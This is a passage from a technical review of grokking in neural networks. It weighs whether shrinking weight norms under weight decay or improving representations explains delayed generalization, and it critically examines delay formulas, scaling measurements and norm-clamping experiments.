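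The border between the regions is tilted because, as in the inequality above, a decoder with messier embeddings needs a larger norm to reach the same training loss. Part of the tilt may come from the size of the embeddings instead of their order. Larger inputs let a decoder produce large outputs with smaller weights, and with p = 10 the linear embeddings have a standard deviation of about 2.9, compared with about 1 for the random ones.

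Liu and colleagues then ask how a network would move across this map. If ℓ(w, m) is the reduced training loss and the decoder and embeddings share a learning rate η, gradient flow with weight decay on the decoder gives

dw/dt = −η(∂ℓ/∂w + λw),  dm/dt = −η ∂ℓ/∂m.

A typical run starts in the high-loss region with disordered embeddings. The strong gradient quickly moves the parameters out of this region, and momentum may move them further. At this point the network has memorized its training pairs.

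With almost no gradient left, the messiness barely changes, while weight decay lowers log w at the constant rate ηλ. Eventually the norm gets so close to the border that the fit starts to worsen and the gradient returns, pushing the norm up and the messiness down. The upward push keeps the network from crossing the border, so it moves along the border toward smaller norms and less messy embeddings until it reaches the solution that generalizes.

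In this model, weight decay affects the embeddings only indirectly. It makes the decoder slightly too small for disordered embeddings, so making them more orderly lowers the training loss. The mechanism resembles the one Pracher and colleagues derive for homogeneous networks, in which the small error that weight decay leaves after fitting drives further feature learning.

### The waiting time with a changing representation

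Three quantities determine how long the slow part takes. L is the logarithm of the ratio of the norm at the start of the drift to the norm of the generalizing solution, h is the messiness the network still has to lose, and θ is the angle between the border and the log w axis.

While the network loses h of messiness along the border, log w falls by h/tan θ. The drift before that therefore covers the remaining L − h/tan θ, at speed ηλ. The path along the border has length h/sin θ. Only the part of the decay that points along the border moves the network there, so its speed is ηλ·cos θ. Adding the two times gives

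t = (L − h/tan θ)/(ηλ) + h/(ηλ·sin θ·cos θ) = (L + h·tan θ)/(ηλ).

When h = 0, this is the earlier waiting time, ln(w₀/w_c)/(ηλ). The term h·tan θ is the extra time needed to improve the representation. For example, suppose the norm has to fall to a third of its value (L = 1.1), h = 1 and ηλ = 0.001.

| Angle θ | Steps of drift | Steps along the border | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 100 | 2,000 | 2,100 |
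| 60° | 520 | 2,310 | 2,830 |
| 75° | 830 | 4,000 | 4,830 |

If the embeddings were orderly from the start, the formula would give 1,100 steps.

The angle θ also depends on the amount of training data. Liu and colleagues drew the line of constant training loss for 25, 35, 45 and 55 training pairs. The lines for 45 and 55 both lead to the generalizing solution, but the line for 55 has a smaller θ, so the network reaches it sooner. The lines for 25 and 35 never reach it, so training longer would not help. This matches the first grokking experiments, where the delay also depended on the amount of data.

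These numbers warrant some caution. If p = 10, as the training-set sizes suggest, a training set of 55 pairs is the whole table and leaves no test pairs, so "generalizing" can only mean reaching the linear embeddings. The threshold of between 35 and 45 pairs is also higher than the one in *Towards Understanding Grokking*, which is near 40% of the table for p = 10, or 22 pairs.

The formula also treats equal changes in log w and m as equal distances. Solving the two equations of motion directly, with w roughly constant along the border, gives L + h·tan θ/w² in the numerator. The delay is still inversely proportional to ηλ and grows with θ, but the relative importance of the two terms depends on the decoder's norm and the definition of messiness.

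Liu and colleagues call the path a "thought experiment". It assumes that the weight direction adjusts quickly, as the fixed-norm curves also require, and that the embeddings move in a straight line from random to linear. They measured the map beneath the path but did not observe any network following the path.

### The norm in a transformer

The weight norm rose and then fell in a real network, as the path implies. When Liu and colleagues trained the transformer of Nanda and colleagues on addition modulo 113, using AdamW with λ = 1, the norm peaked during overfitting and ended below its starting value.

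The starting norm lies below the norm of the memorized solution and above the norm of the solution that implements the rule, which is the order that a representation-dependent critical norm requires. However, the peak norm may overstate the norm needed to memorize the training data, because larger weights keep lowering the cross-entropy loss even after every training answer is right.

Nanda and colleagues divide a run of the same kind into three phases. Memorization lasts until about step 1,400. From then until about step 9,400, the network builds its rule for addition while the test loss stays flat and the sum of squared weights falls smoothly. Between about steps 9,400 and 14,000, the network discards what it memorized, and both the sum of squared weights and the test loss fall sharply.

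They detected the hidden progress by deleting the five frequencies that the network's final rule uses from its scores, then measuring the training loss again. This would barely raise the loss if the network relied only on memorized answers. The loss after deletion rose throughout the middle phase, so the network was already relying on the rule long before its test accuracy improved.

The norm therefore starts to fall long before the visible jump. A threshold in the norm could still trigger the jump, but much of the rule has formed by then. In a run without weight decay, the loss after deletion never rose, which suggests that the rule never began to form. Weight decay thus seems to help build the rule as well as remove the memorized answers. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, can do so too. When Nanda and colleagues used it instead of weight decay, all three runs grokked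 at dropout rates of 0.2 and 0.5.

### Why MNIST is different

Liu and colleagues repeated the two-variable analysis on all 60,000 MNIST training images. At m = 1 the inputs are the raw pixels, and at m = 0 every pixel equals the label, so an image of a 2 becomes a square filled with 2s. The training and test losses looked alike, and neither depended much on m. The raw pixels already work well as inputs, so the analysis predicts no delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

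By their estimate, the quality of the representation makes the difference between 95% and 100% test accuracy for an MNIST classifier, but between guessing and perfect accuracy in arithmetic. This is a good explanation for why the delay is much more dramatic in arithmetic, and it also explains why MNIST networks with enlarged weights often start their late improvement well above chance.

The comparison has two weaknesses. A network can't change its pixels as it can its embeddings, so m on MNIST measures only how sensitive the losses are to the input. Large weights also cause little harm with 60,000 images, so a map for the 1,000 images used in the grokking runs would be a fairer comparison with arithmetic.

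### Norm or representation?

The norm explanation can still cover arithmetic if the critical norm w_c depends on the representation, but then representation learning is a large part of the explanation. We could predict the delay from the starting norm and the weight decay if w_c were fixed. If w_c falls as the embeddings improve, we also need to know how fast they improve, which the norm alone does not determine.

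Initialization scale matters even in arithmetic tasks. As Mohamadi and colleagues shrank the default initial weights of two-layer networks on modular addition, the gap between training and test accuracy narrowed until it disappeared. Both accuracies also rose more slowly, so some of the gap closed because memorization came later. Liu and colleagues nearly removed the delay in their transformer by holding its norm at 0.8 times the starting value. The transformer's time to generalize was also inversely proportional to λ over roughly two orders of magnitude in λ, although the formula predicts this with or without the representation term.

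*Towards Understanding Grokking* presents a theory without weight norm that predicts both a critical amount of data and a shorter delay with more data. The theory models only the embeddings, and training pulls together the embedding sums of pairs that have the same answer. With enough training pairs, only evenly spaced embeddings can make the sums match for every shared answer. The predicted times follow the trend in real networks, but not the exact values.

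Changing the embeddings directly gives stronger evidence. In *Let Me Grok for You*, Xu, Ni and colleagues (2025) trained a feed-forward network on 25% of the table for addition modulo 113, with four kinds of input. The network memorized and generalized at the same time when they encoded each number as sines and cosines. It grokked when they used arbitrary symbols instead, and tuning the initialization scale didn't remove the delay. Embeddings from an OpenAI text model, which carry general information about numbers, didn't remove it either.

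The inequality alone doesn't easily explain the result with sines and cosines. If ordinary weights are too large for a good representation, a network given a good representation at the start should begin above its critical norm and show a delay. It showed none, which suggests that a large norm does little harm once the inputs are in the right form. But the four kinds of input differ in size and dimension, so the comparison doesn't keep the scale of the network's outputs fixed.

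Xu, Ni and colleagues also initialized a larger network with embeddings from a small network that had partly learned the task. A two-layer transformer initialized this way reached 95% test accuracy 46 epochs after it reached 95% training accuracy. With Grokfast, which amplifies the slow components of the gradient, the gap was 1,119 epochs.

Pracher and colleagues tested the effect of better features without replacing the inputs. They trained 40 pairs of two-layer networks on addition modulo 97, with the same initial weights and data within each pair. For the first 3,000 steps, one network in each pair also had a penalty that pulled the structure of its features, regardless of their overall size, toward that of a trained network. Both networks then trained on the same objective. The networks that had received the penalty reached 50% test accuracy after 13,528 steps on average, compared with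 20,200 for the others. The initial norm and weight decay can't explain this difference because they were the same within each pair, though the penalty may have changed the norm during training.

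## Measurements: the norm at generalization and the length of the delay

If the norm explanation is right, the delay in ordinary training runs should be inversely proportional to the weight decay λ, and runs with the same λ but different other settings should generalize at about the same norm. Researchers can check both predictions by observing runs without intervening in them, but these observations can't show that the norm causes the generalization.

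### Tests of the 1/λ rule

In the runs by Liu and colleagues described earlier, the rule held over about two orders of magnitude in λ for a transformer on modular addition, but only for λ between about 0.1 and 1 on MNIST. The transformer consistently took longer with some random seeds than with others, but the rule fitted each seed well.

Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found a similarly good fit with a different optimizer. They trained MLPs with four hidden layers of 512 units on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97. They used gradient descent with momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step. Raising λ from 0.0001 to 0.001 cut the mean delay from 220,000 steps to about 25,000, close to the tenfold drop the rule predicts. At λ = 0.002 the network could no longer fit its training data.

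Their transformer, trained with AdamW, followed the rule only at small λ. Its mean delay fell from about 203,000 steps at λ = 0.1 to 35,000 at λ = 0.5, then rose to 65,000 at λ = 2 and fell again to 24,000 at λ = 5. Each mean is over three seeds, with wide scatter. With five seeds, the mean delay was 50,800 steps at both λ = 1 and λ = 5, where the rule predicts a fivefold difference.

The largest sweep, in Kataria's *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026), covers 384 combinations of network width, training fraction, learning rate η and weight decay λ. It uses MLPs with two hidden layers, trained with AdamW on addition modulo 113 and division modulo 97. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 grokked within 150,000 steps. Their grokking time was roughly proportional to λ^(−0.64) and η^(−0.50), so doubling λ shortened it by a factor of about 1.6, where a 1/λ law would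 give 2. Doubling the training fraction had a much larger effect, cutting the grokking time to about a quarter.

The measured dependence on λ is weak partly because Kataria fitted the grokking time, which includes the time to memorize, whereas the rule applies only to the delay. The sweep also includes runs trained on 97% of the table, where there is little delay to shorten.

In the norm-separation paper of Truong and colleagues, the measured effect of λ depends on whether one uses the grokking time or the delay. They trained one-layer transformers with AdamW on half of the table for p = 97. Raising λ from 0.1 to 1 shortened the grokking time sixfold, from 12,700 to 2,100 steps, but their adjusted times imply that the delay fell about twelvefold, from roughly 12,100 to 1,000 steps.

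The learning rate should have the same effect as λ, because only the product ηλ appears in the waiting-time formula. But in the same paper, reducing η from 0.002 to 0.0001 made the grokking time 119 times as long instead of the predicted 20 times. Truong and colleagues fit a straight line to the grokking time against 1/η and report an R² of 0.92. The line's intercept is about −10,700 steps, so the fit doesn't show that grokking time is proportional to 1/η.

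The table lists the exponents in these studies. An exponent of 1 means inverse proportion. The first two rows compare the ends of each range.

| Study | Network and optimizer | Exponent of 1/λ | Exponent of 1/η |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manir and Rupa | MLP, gradient descent with momentum | 0.9 | not varied |
| Truong and colleagues, norm-separation paper | transformer, AdamW | 0.8 for grokking time, 1.1 for delay | 1.6 for grokking time |
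| Truong and colleagues, first-passage paper | transformer, AdamW | 1.26 | 1.02 |
| Kataria | MLP, AdamW | 0.64 for grokking time | 0.50 for grokking time |

The delay therefore falls roughly as 1/λ in a middle range of λ, but the evidence for the same dependence on η is weaker.

### The norm at grokking

Manir and Rupa also recorded the root-mean-square (RMS) weight, w/√N, every 2,000 steps in six runs with one seed each. In every run, the RMS weight fell quickly toward a low plateau, and the network grokked near the bottom of the fall. For the five networks of width 512, the RMS weight at grokking was 0.0219 ± 0.0032. Manir and Rupa conclude that there is a threshold that depends on the network's width but not on its architecture, activation or optimizer.

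The last column of the table below converts their figures to the weight norm w, using parameter counts calculated from the layer sizes. GELU is a smooth variant of ReLU.

| Network | λ | RMS weight at grokking | Approximate w |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, width 256, GELU | 0.002 | 0.0695 | 30 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU | 0.0005 | 0.0236 | 25 |
| MLP, width 512, GELU | 0.001 | 0.0225 | 24 |
| MLP, width 512, ReLU | 0.0005 | 0.0219 | 23 |
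| Transformer, width 512 | 1 | 0.0254 | 46 |
| Transformer, width 512 | 5 | 0.0160 | 29 |

Much of the agreement between architectures in RMS weight comes from dividing the norm by √N, where N is the number of weights. The transformer has almost three times as many weights as the wide MLPs, and at λ = 1 it grokked at nearly twice their norm. The narrow MLP looks like an outlier in RMS weight but not in norm. The transformer's norm at grokking was 37% lower at λ = 5 than at λ = 1.

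Manir and Rupa point out that the ReLU and GELU networks grokked at nearly the same norm, although ReLU took 6.9 times as long. But the GELU run in that comparison had twice the weight decay of the ReLU run. With equal weight decay, ReLU took 3.3 times as long.

In their paper on the grokking timescale, Truong and colleagues found that the norm at grokking varied much less when they kept the task and λ fixed. They trained MLPs on modular addition with 12 to 16 seeds per setting. For p = 59, the norm at grokking stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. At λ = 3, it stayed between 48.7 and 49.1 over a tenfold range of learning rates, although the grokking time changed sevenfold.

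The norm at grokking isn't universal. It falls from about 63 to 49 as λ rises from 0.3 to 3, and it grows with the size of the task, from 42 at p = 29 to 67 at p = 97. In a one-layer transformer with layer normalization, the total norm at grokking varied by 15–17% across training fractions, while the norm of the last weight matrix, which sets the size of the scores, varied by only 3–5%. This fits the earlier evidence that the norm affects grokking mainly through the scale of the outputs.

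Kataria compared the norms at memorization and at generalization in 20 runs, of which 14 had a substantial delay. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization, with a median of 0.42 times its value at memorization. But the norm at memorization didn't predict the grokking time, with a rank correlation of 0.06. There were only 14 runs, and they also differed in λ, η and training data, so a moderate correlation could easily go unnoticed. Kataria adds that networks whose norm fell faster grokked sooner, but stronger weight decay could cause both.

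### Why weight decay alone can produce a stable norm

Weight decay can make the norm at grokking always the same, which looks like a threshold even if there is none. Weight decay shrinks the weights while the cross-entropy gradient increases them. The gradient's effect weakens as the scores grow, so the norm settles where the two effects cancel.

Take a model with a single weight w and the loss e^(−w). The gradient pushes w up with strength e^(−w), and weight decay pulls it down with strength λw, so w settles where

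λw = e^(−w).

With λ = 0.01, w stops at 3.39, and with λ = 0.001 it stops at 5.25. The learning rate η affects how quickly w gets there but not where it stops. This model has no test data and nothing to generalize, yet its final norm behaves much like the recorded critical norms, in that it doesn't depend on η and changes only moderately when λ changes tenfold.

If a network's norm has nearly settled by the time it generalizes, the norms measured in different runs will agree even if something else triggers generalization, such as the slow growth of useful features. Truong and colleagues themselves describe the shift with λ as consistent with such an equilibrium. They also found that raising the accuracy threshold for grokking from 80% to 95% changed the measured norm by less than 2%. They take this as a sign of an internal threshold, but a norm that has almost stopped changing would give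 the same result.

Random variation in the steps can also stop the norm from shrinking, as in the noise floor mentioned earlier. For AdamW, the first-passage paper of Truong and colleagues gives this floor, for the squared norm of a weight vector with C entries, as

V∞ ≈ ηC/(2λ).

A tenfold larger learning rate η would make the norm at this floor about 3.2 times as large. The MLPs whose norm at grokking didn't depend on η therefore fit a balance between decay and the loss gradient better than one between decay and random steps.

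Some recorded norms come from networks whose norm was still changing. In the main setting of the first-passage paper, transformers memorized at a norm of about 109 and reached 50% test accuracy at a norm of about 50, but the norm eventually fell to about 22. These networks generalized while their norm was still falling fast, so an equilibrium can't explain the norm of 50.

### The norm-separation delay law

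If the norm at grokking changes with λ, a formula for the delay has to use measured norms instead of one fixed w_c. The norm-separation paper does this with V_mem, the squared norm at memorization, and V_post, the squared norm after grokking:

grokking delay ∝ ln(V_mem/V_post)/(ηλ).

This law starts from the norm at memorization rather than the initial norm used in the formula of Liu and colleagues, so it allows for growth in the norm between initialization and memorization. Truong and colleagues prove the law up to constant factors for gradient descent with weight decay, assuming that the training gradient is zero wherever the network fits its data. If decay acts alone, the constant is 1/2.

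One example is their sweep over λ for addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and ten seeds per value. The predicted delays below use the constant 1/2, and the measured delays are approximate values derived from the paper's adjusted times.

| λ | Runs that grokked | V_mem | V_post | ln(V_mem/V_post) | Predicted delay | Measured delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 of 10 | 13,419 | 1,942 | 1.94 | 9,700 | 12,100 |
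| 0.3 | 10 of 10 | 10,272 | 970 | 2.37 | 3,950 | 4,200 |
| 0.5 | 10 of 10 | 6,225 | 568 | 2.40 | 2,400 | 2,100 |
| 1 | 10 of 10 | 2,648 | 266 | 2.28 | 1,140 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 3 of 10 | 599 | 602 | about 0 | about 0 | unclear |

For λ from 0.1 to 1, the law matches the measured delays to within about 20% without any fitted constant. The agreement is good, but the law uses V_post, which is known only after the network has grokked.

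At λ = 0.01, none of the ten runs grokked. Truong and colleagues say that weight decay was too weak to create a gap between the two norms. But they stopped these runs after 15,000 steps, when V had fallen by only 19%, from 14,686 to 11,877. If grokking requires the same log ratio as at λ = 0.1, the law predicts a delay of about 97,000 steps. The first-passage paper reports no grokking at λ = 0.01 within 50,000 steps, but that is also shorter than the predicted delay. So neither result shows that networks never grok at λ = 0.01.

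At λ = 2, the norm was no higher at memorization than afterwards, so the law predicts no delay. Three runs grokked, after about 44,000 steps on average. These runs contradict the law unless they also took about that long to memorize. At λ = 5, no runs grokked. Truong and colleagues explain that such strong decay keeps the network from reaching a memorized state with a large norm.

The upper limit on λ depends on the setup. Manir and Rupa's transformer grokked with all three seeds at both λ = 2 and λ = 5, and nearly all of Kataria's MLPs grokked at λ = 1 and λ = 3.

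In this sweep, V_post is almost inversely proportional to λ between 0.3 and 1, as the floor ηC/(2λ) predicts. The norm after grokking may therefore depend more on the strength of the weight decay than on how large the weights must be to implement a rule for addition.

The log ratio varies little between λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, so these runs mainly test the 1/λ rule. To test the logarithm, Truong and colleagues varied p from 53 to 127 at λ = 1 and found a correlation of 0.91 between the predicted and measured delays. However, the delay fell by a factor of 3.6 over this range, while the log ratio fell by a factor of only 1.7. A larger p also provides more training pairs, which could shorten the delay for other reasons.

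For multiplication modulo 97, the log ratio was only about 20% larger than for addition, but the delay was 3.5 times as long (3,320 steps versus 950). Truong and colleagues say that the larger ratio predicts the longer delay, but the increase in the ratio accounts for only a small part of the difference.

They also prove, under similar assumptions, that a delay can occur only if V_mem is larger than V_post. They test this on sparse parity, where the answer depends only on whether an odd number of three particular input bits are 1. All 15 MLPs generalized no later than they fitted the training data, while their norms rose. The first-passage paper reports the same for three more runs. Yet the paper on the grokking timescale, which shares three of the four authors, lists sparse parity as a task that shows grokking.

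The amount of training data might explain the disagreement. The first-passage paper used 2,048 training examples of 20 bits, which may be enough for the network to find the three relevant bits without memorizing first. In that case, the missing delay is weak evidence for the theorem, because plentiful data can remove the delay regardless of the norm.

### Predicting the delay under AdamW

The first-passage paper adapts the law to AdamW and tries to predict the delay before the network groks. It replaces V_post with a fixed value V*, the squared norm at which test accuracy reaches 50%, and adds a correction κ:

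grokking delay ≈ ln(V_mem/V*)/(2κηλ).

With κ = 1, this is the formula for decay alone. The factor of 0.24 given earlier for a one-layer transformer is the median κ over 39 runs. For the predictions, Truong and colleagues calibrated both constants on ten runs with η = 0.001, λ = 1 and p = 97, which gave κ = 0.252 and V* = 2,501. A network that memorizes at a norm of 109 under these settings has V_mem ≈ 11,900, so the predicted delay is

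ln(11,900/2,501)/(2 × 0.252 × 0.001 × 1) ≈ 3,100 steps.

They then predicted the delays of 26 transformer runs with other values of η and λ. The mean error was 17.7%, although the longest delay was 41 times the shortest. Grokking times vary by about 20% between seeds at identical settings, so a much smaller error would be hard to achieve. The mean error was 18.0% when they included MLPs, and 23.3% over 46 runs when they also varied p. For p = 53 alone, the mean error was 67%.

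The norm-separation and first-passage papers have the same four authors but give very different rates for AdamW. In the norm-separation paper, the squared norm shrinks at a rate of 1.41ηλ, and the authors conclude that AdamW speeds up the shrinking. In the first-passage paper, the rate is 2 × 0.24ηλ = 0.48ηλ, and they conclude that AdamW slows it down.

Part of the conflict comes from definitions. The norm-separation paper compares its rate for the squared norm with ηλ, the rate at which weight decay alone shrinks the norm itself, which makes AdamW look faster than decay alone. Decay alone shrinks the squared norm at a rate of 2ηλ, and both measurements show slower shrinking than that.

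The two papers also fit different curves. The norm-separation paper fits an exponential that levels off at a constant, while the first-passage paper fits a straight line to the logarithm of V. If V approaches a floor, its logarithm flattens and the straight line underestimates the initial rate. For example, suppose V starts at 4,000 and approaches a floor of 300 at a rate of 0.0014 per step. A straight line through the first and last values of the logarithm in a 3,000-step run gives a rate of 0.0008.

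The first-passage paper explains this bias. When it allows for a floor, it finds rates between 0.31 and 0.86 times the rate for decay alone, depending on the architecture and settings. The corresponding ratio in the norm-separation paper, 1.41/2 = 0.70, is in this range. The value κ = 0.24 therefore depends partly on the fitting method and doesn't measure how fast AdamW shrinks the weights. It can still give useful predictions because it was calibrated on real runs.

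The accurate predictions are also weaker evidence for a critical norm than they seem. The first 26 runs differed mainly in η and λ, so a formula of the form c/(ηλ) with one fitted constant might predict the delay nearly as well. When Truong and colleagues used each run's own V_post instead of the fixed V*, the error rose from 17.7% to 32.8%. When they fitted the delay as a power of ln(V_mem/V_post) across runs, the exponent was −0.91 instead of the 1 that the law predicts, and R² was only 0.08.

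They found that the ratio V*/V_mem is more stable than V* itself, varying by about 14% across 15 settings of the one-layer transformer. In the example above, the norm falls to 0.46 times its value at memorization, close to Kataria's median of 0.42 for MLPs. If this ratio is nearly constant, so is its logarithm, and the predicted delay depends only on ηλ and κ. That would explain why Kataria could not predict the grokking time from the norm at memorization. A constant ratio could mean that the weights have to shrink by that much before the network can generalize, or only that they shrink by that much in the time generalization takes. To distinguish these explanations, researchers have to change the norm directly.

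## Interventions: holding or changing the norm during training

In an ordinary run, the network's features, the size of its scores and the direction of its weights all change while the norm falls. To separate the norm's effect from theirs, an experimenter has to hold the norm fixed or change it directly, and see whether the grokking time changes.

In 2022, Liu and colleagues held the weight norm fixed while training the transformer that groks on addition modulo 113. They multiplied its initial weights by 0.8 and rescaled the weights after every step to keep the norm constant. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. In an unconstrained run, the norm climbs above its starting value during memorization, so the constraint removes the large-norm stage. In further runs at fixed norms, they found the L and U shapes for α between 0.1 and 4, and a smallest workable training set of about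 25% of the table.

This is good evidence that keeping the norm small removes the delay. It is weaker evidence about the effect of large norms, because a network that ends a fixed-norm run with a high test loss might never generalize at that norm, or might just need more steps.

### Holding the norm at several values

In a June 2026 paper on the grokking timescale, Truong and colleagues tested this by holding the norm at four values and training for much longer. They trained an MLP on 40% of the table for addition modulo 59, with λ = 1. When the norm is not held fixed, this network groks at a norm of about 54.6, which I will call its usual norm.

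They then repeated each run with the same initial weights and training pairs, but clamped the norm from a fixed step after memorization. They did this by rescaling the weights after every step so that the norm stayed at 0.85, 1.00, 1.15 or 1.30 times its usual value. They used 16 seeds for each combination of norm and learning rate, and stopped the runs after 30,000 steps. The table shows the median grokking times in steps.

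| Held norm | Multiple of usual norm | η = 0.001 | η = 0.002 | η = 0.004 | η = 0.008 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.4 | 0.85 | 1,492 | 916 | 697 | 587 |
| 54.6 | 1.00 | 4,077 | 2,891 | 1,961 | 1,256 |
| 62.8 | 1.15 | 13,426 | 12,317 | 10,221 | 8,007 |
| 71.0 | 1.30 | 27,925 | 23,168 | 19,501 | 16,893 |

The networks grokked at every norm tested, so on this task a network doesn't need to reach a particular norm before it can generalize. But at η = 0.001, holding the norm 1.5 times as high made grokking take 19 times as long. An eightfold change in the learning rate changed the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2.

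In the slowest setting, no network grokked before step 20,000. Stopping the experiment there would have made a large norm appear to prevent grokking, a conclusion Truong and colleagues say they drew in an earlier report. In two of the cells for the largest norm, a few of the 16 seeds still hadn't finished grokking by step 30,000, so those two medians are slightly too low.

The result also affects how to interpret the right side of the U-shaped test loss curve. If the networks there would generalize given more steps, their test loss depends partly on when the experimenter stops training.

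### The exponential fit and its limits

Truong and colleagues describe the slowdown with an exponential. If ρ is the held norm divided by the usual norm, then

grokking time ∝ e^(kρ),

with k ≈ 7.4 for ρ between 0.85 and 1.15. In a finer sweep over ten norms at η = 0.001, they found k = 7.64, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.47 to 7.81, and the exponential fitted well up to ρ = 1.25. At this rate, the grokking time doubles each time the held norm rises by another 9% of its usual value.

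Beyond that, the growth slows. At ρ = 1.30, the grokking time was about 0.7 times the exponential prediction. For addition modulo 41, it was only 0.39 times the prediction, or 39,000 steps instead of 100,000. All the seeds in these two tests grokked well within the 160,000-step limit, so stopping early doesn't explain the shortfall.

The exponent k varied little with the size of the table. It stayed between 7.1 and 7.9 for p = 41, 53, 59 and 71, and a single value of 7.5 fitted all four. With p = 31 and ρ = 0.85, the network memorized its training pairs but didn't grok within the limit. The norm may have been too small for the solution that generalizes.

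The evidence that the slowdown is steep is stronger than the evidence that it is exponential. An exponential would multiply the grokking time by the same factor for each equal increase in ρ, but at η = 0.008, raising ρ from 0.85 to 1.00 doubled the time, while raising it from 1.00 to 1.15 multiplied it by 6.4. At η = 0.001, a power law in which the time grows as the seventh power of the norm fits the four medians in the table about as well as an exponential. The two curves are close within the tested range but differ greatly outside it.

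### Brief changes wash out

Rescaling itself doesn't cause the slowdown. Networks clamped at ρ = 1.00 were rescaled the same way and grokked at about the same time as unconstrained ones. The clamp also let the optimizer move norm between layers, and the layers' shares of the total drifted about as much as in unconstrained training.

Changing the norm once has little effect on when a network groks. Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights once, to between 0.70 and 1.30 times the usual norm, and then let training continue. The median grokking time stayed within about 15% of the control. Starting from smaller weights didn't change the grokking time either, because the norm soon returned to its usual course. This suggests that in Liu and colleagues' constant-norm experiment, holding the norm down did more to remove the delay than starting with smaller weights did.

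These null results depend on strong weight decay. At ηλ = 0.001, decay alone removes a 30% excess in the norm in about 260 steps, a small fraction of the 4,077 steps the network needs. With λ = 0.01, this would take about 26,000 steps. A one-time change to the norm therefore fades quickly here, which doesn't contradict the MNIST experiments, where very large initial weights and weak decay can keep the norm high for most of the run.

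### Is a clamp different from weight decay?

Networks held below their usual norm grokked sooner, but so did networks trained with stronger weight decay. Truong and colleagues trained unconstrained networks with weight decay λ from 1 to 8 and plotted grokking time against the norm at grokking. The networks held at low norms fell on the same curve, so the researchers don't claim that the norm sped up grokking separately from weight decay.

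They claim that the slowdown above the usual norm is separate, because no decay setting takes a network to norms of 63 to 71. But their comparison includes no λ below 1, and elsewhere in the paper they report that networks with λ = 0.3 grok at a norm of about 63. If the grokking time is inversely proportional to λ, such a network should take about 4,077/0.3 ≈ 13,600 steps, which is close to the 13,426 steps taken by the network clamped at a norm of 62.8.

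The match may be partly luck, but there is reason to expect something like it, because weight decay and the clamp each multiply all the weights by a single factor at each step. A clamp is therefore almost the same as weight decay whose strength varies to keep the norm constant. Holding the norm high amounts to weakening the decay.

The clamping experiment shows that forcing the norm up delays generalization, which observing ordinary runs could not establish, but it doesn't show that the norm has an effect apart from the strength of weight decay, λ. On sparse parity, Truong and colleagues themselves found that clamping the norm, up or down, gave the same results as changing λ.

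### The freeze experiment

A month earlier, Truong and colleagues had reported in the first-passage paper that freezing the norm stops grokking altogether. They trained a one-layer transformer on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97, with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and intervened as soon as training accuracy reached 99%.

| Intervention at memorization | Runs that grokked within 30,000 steps | Final turn of the weight vector |
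|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 75–80° |
| All weights multiplied by 0.9 once | 3 of 3 | 75–80° |
| Norm frozen at its current value | 0 of 3 | 13° |
| Weight decay switched off | 0 of 3 | 10° |

Truong and colleagues combine the last two rows into 0 of 6 and conclude that the norm has to shrink. But only three of those runs had a frozen norm; in the other three, the norm was free to move and grew. Freezing the norm also cancels weight decay, because the rescaling after each step undoes the shrinkage, so all six runs also lacked effective weight decay.

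The exponential from the clamp experiment could in principle explain why the three frozen runs did not generalize within 30,000 steps. They stayed at a norm of about 109, while the controls generalized at around 50, which gives ρ ≈ 2.2. With k = 7.5, the exponential predicts that grokking takes e^(7.5 × 1.2), or about 8,000, times as long. The controls needed roughly 3,000 steps, so the frozen networks would need about 24 million. The seventh-power law predicts a factor of only about 250, but that is still 750,000 steps. Under either formula, 30,000 steps would be far too few to distinguish a very long delay from prevention.

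This makes the two experiments compatible, but it doesn't show that the exponential explains the frozen runs. The calculation extends the curve from ρ = 1.30 to 2.2, although the curve was already bending at 1.30. It also applies the exponent from an MLP to a transformer with layer normalization, and the June paper reports that such a network responds quite differently to a clamp.

The one-time reduction also fits poorly with the first-passage formula. Multiplying the weights by 0.9 cuts the squared norm by 19%, which should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. The measured median change was an increase of 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from −353 to +419. Truong and colleagues point out that rescaling doesn't change the weight vector's direction, and that the direction takes its own time to change enough for the model to generalize. With three seeds, they can rule out only changes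 of about 30% or more.

### What layer normalization changes

Layer normalization takes the list of numbers that represents an input at some point in the network, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling the weights that produced the list doubles every number in it, but the division cancels the doubling, so the norm of those weights does not affect what the network computes.

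Suppose a network computes the same function with weights W and cW for every positive c. The loss is then constant along the line from the origin through W, so its gradient is perpendicular to W. Weight decay moves W only along that line, so it changes the length of W but can't by itself change the function.

A transformer is only partly like this. Its layers add their outputs to a running total, so the relative size of one layer's weights still matters. The last weight matrix comes after the final normalization, so its norm directly sets the size of the output scores.

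Truong and colleagues also clamped the weight norm in a one-layer attention model, with and without layer normalization. Without layer normalization, the model usually grokked at a norm of about 37, and the held norm had an even stronger effect than in the MLP.

| Held norm | Multiple of usual norm | Median grokking time (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 | 0.85 | 718 |
| 36.9 | 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 42.4 | 1.15 | 73,966 |
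| 44.3 | 1.20 | 99,920 |

The exponent was about 15.5, twice that of the MLP, and the growth again slowed at the largest norm. With layer normalization, they clamped one group of weights at a time. Holding the last matrix above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of two, and clamping an earlier group had a similar effect.

This pattern fits the temperature experiments on modular addition, where shrinking the scores removed most of the delay caused by a large norm. With layer normalization, the norm of most of the weights no longer affects the size of the scores, and clamping the norm loses most of its effect.

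It also makes the frozen transformer harder to explain. If its delay had only doubled, it should have grokked long before step 30,000. The difference may arise because the freeze fixed the norm of all the weights together at more than twice its usual value, which is a stronger intervention than clamping one group.

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (Verma, 2026) reports another intervention on a transformer with layer normalization. The main model has four layers, each with eight attention heads, which determine how much each input symbol influences the others. In ten pairs of runs at λ = 0.05, resetting attention heads to new random weights changed how much the heads differed from one another after grokking. A matched clip of the weight norm did not. Truong and colleagues cite this as support for their account of normalization, but it is weak evidence about the delay because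 the outcome is how much the heads differ, not when the network generalizes.

### Changing the shape of a weight matrix

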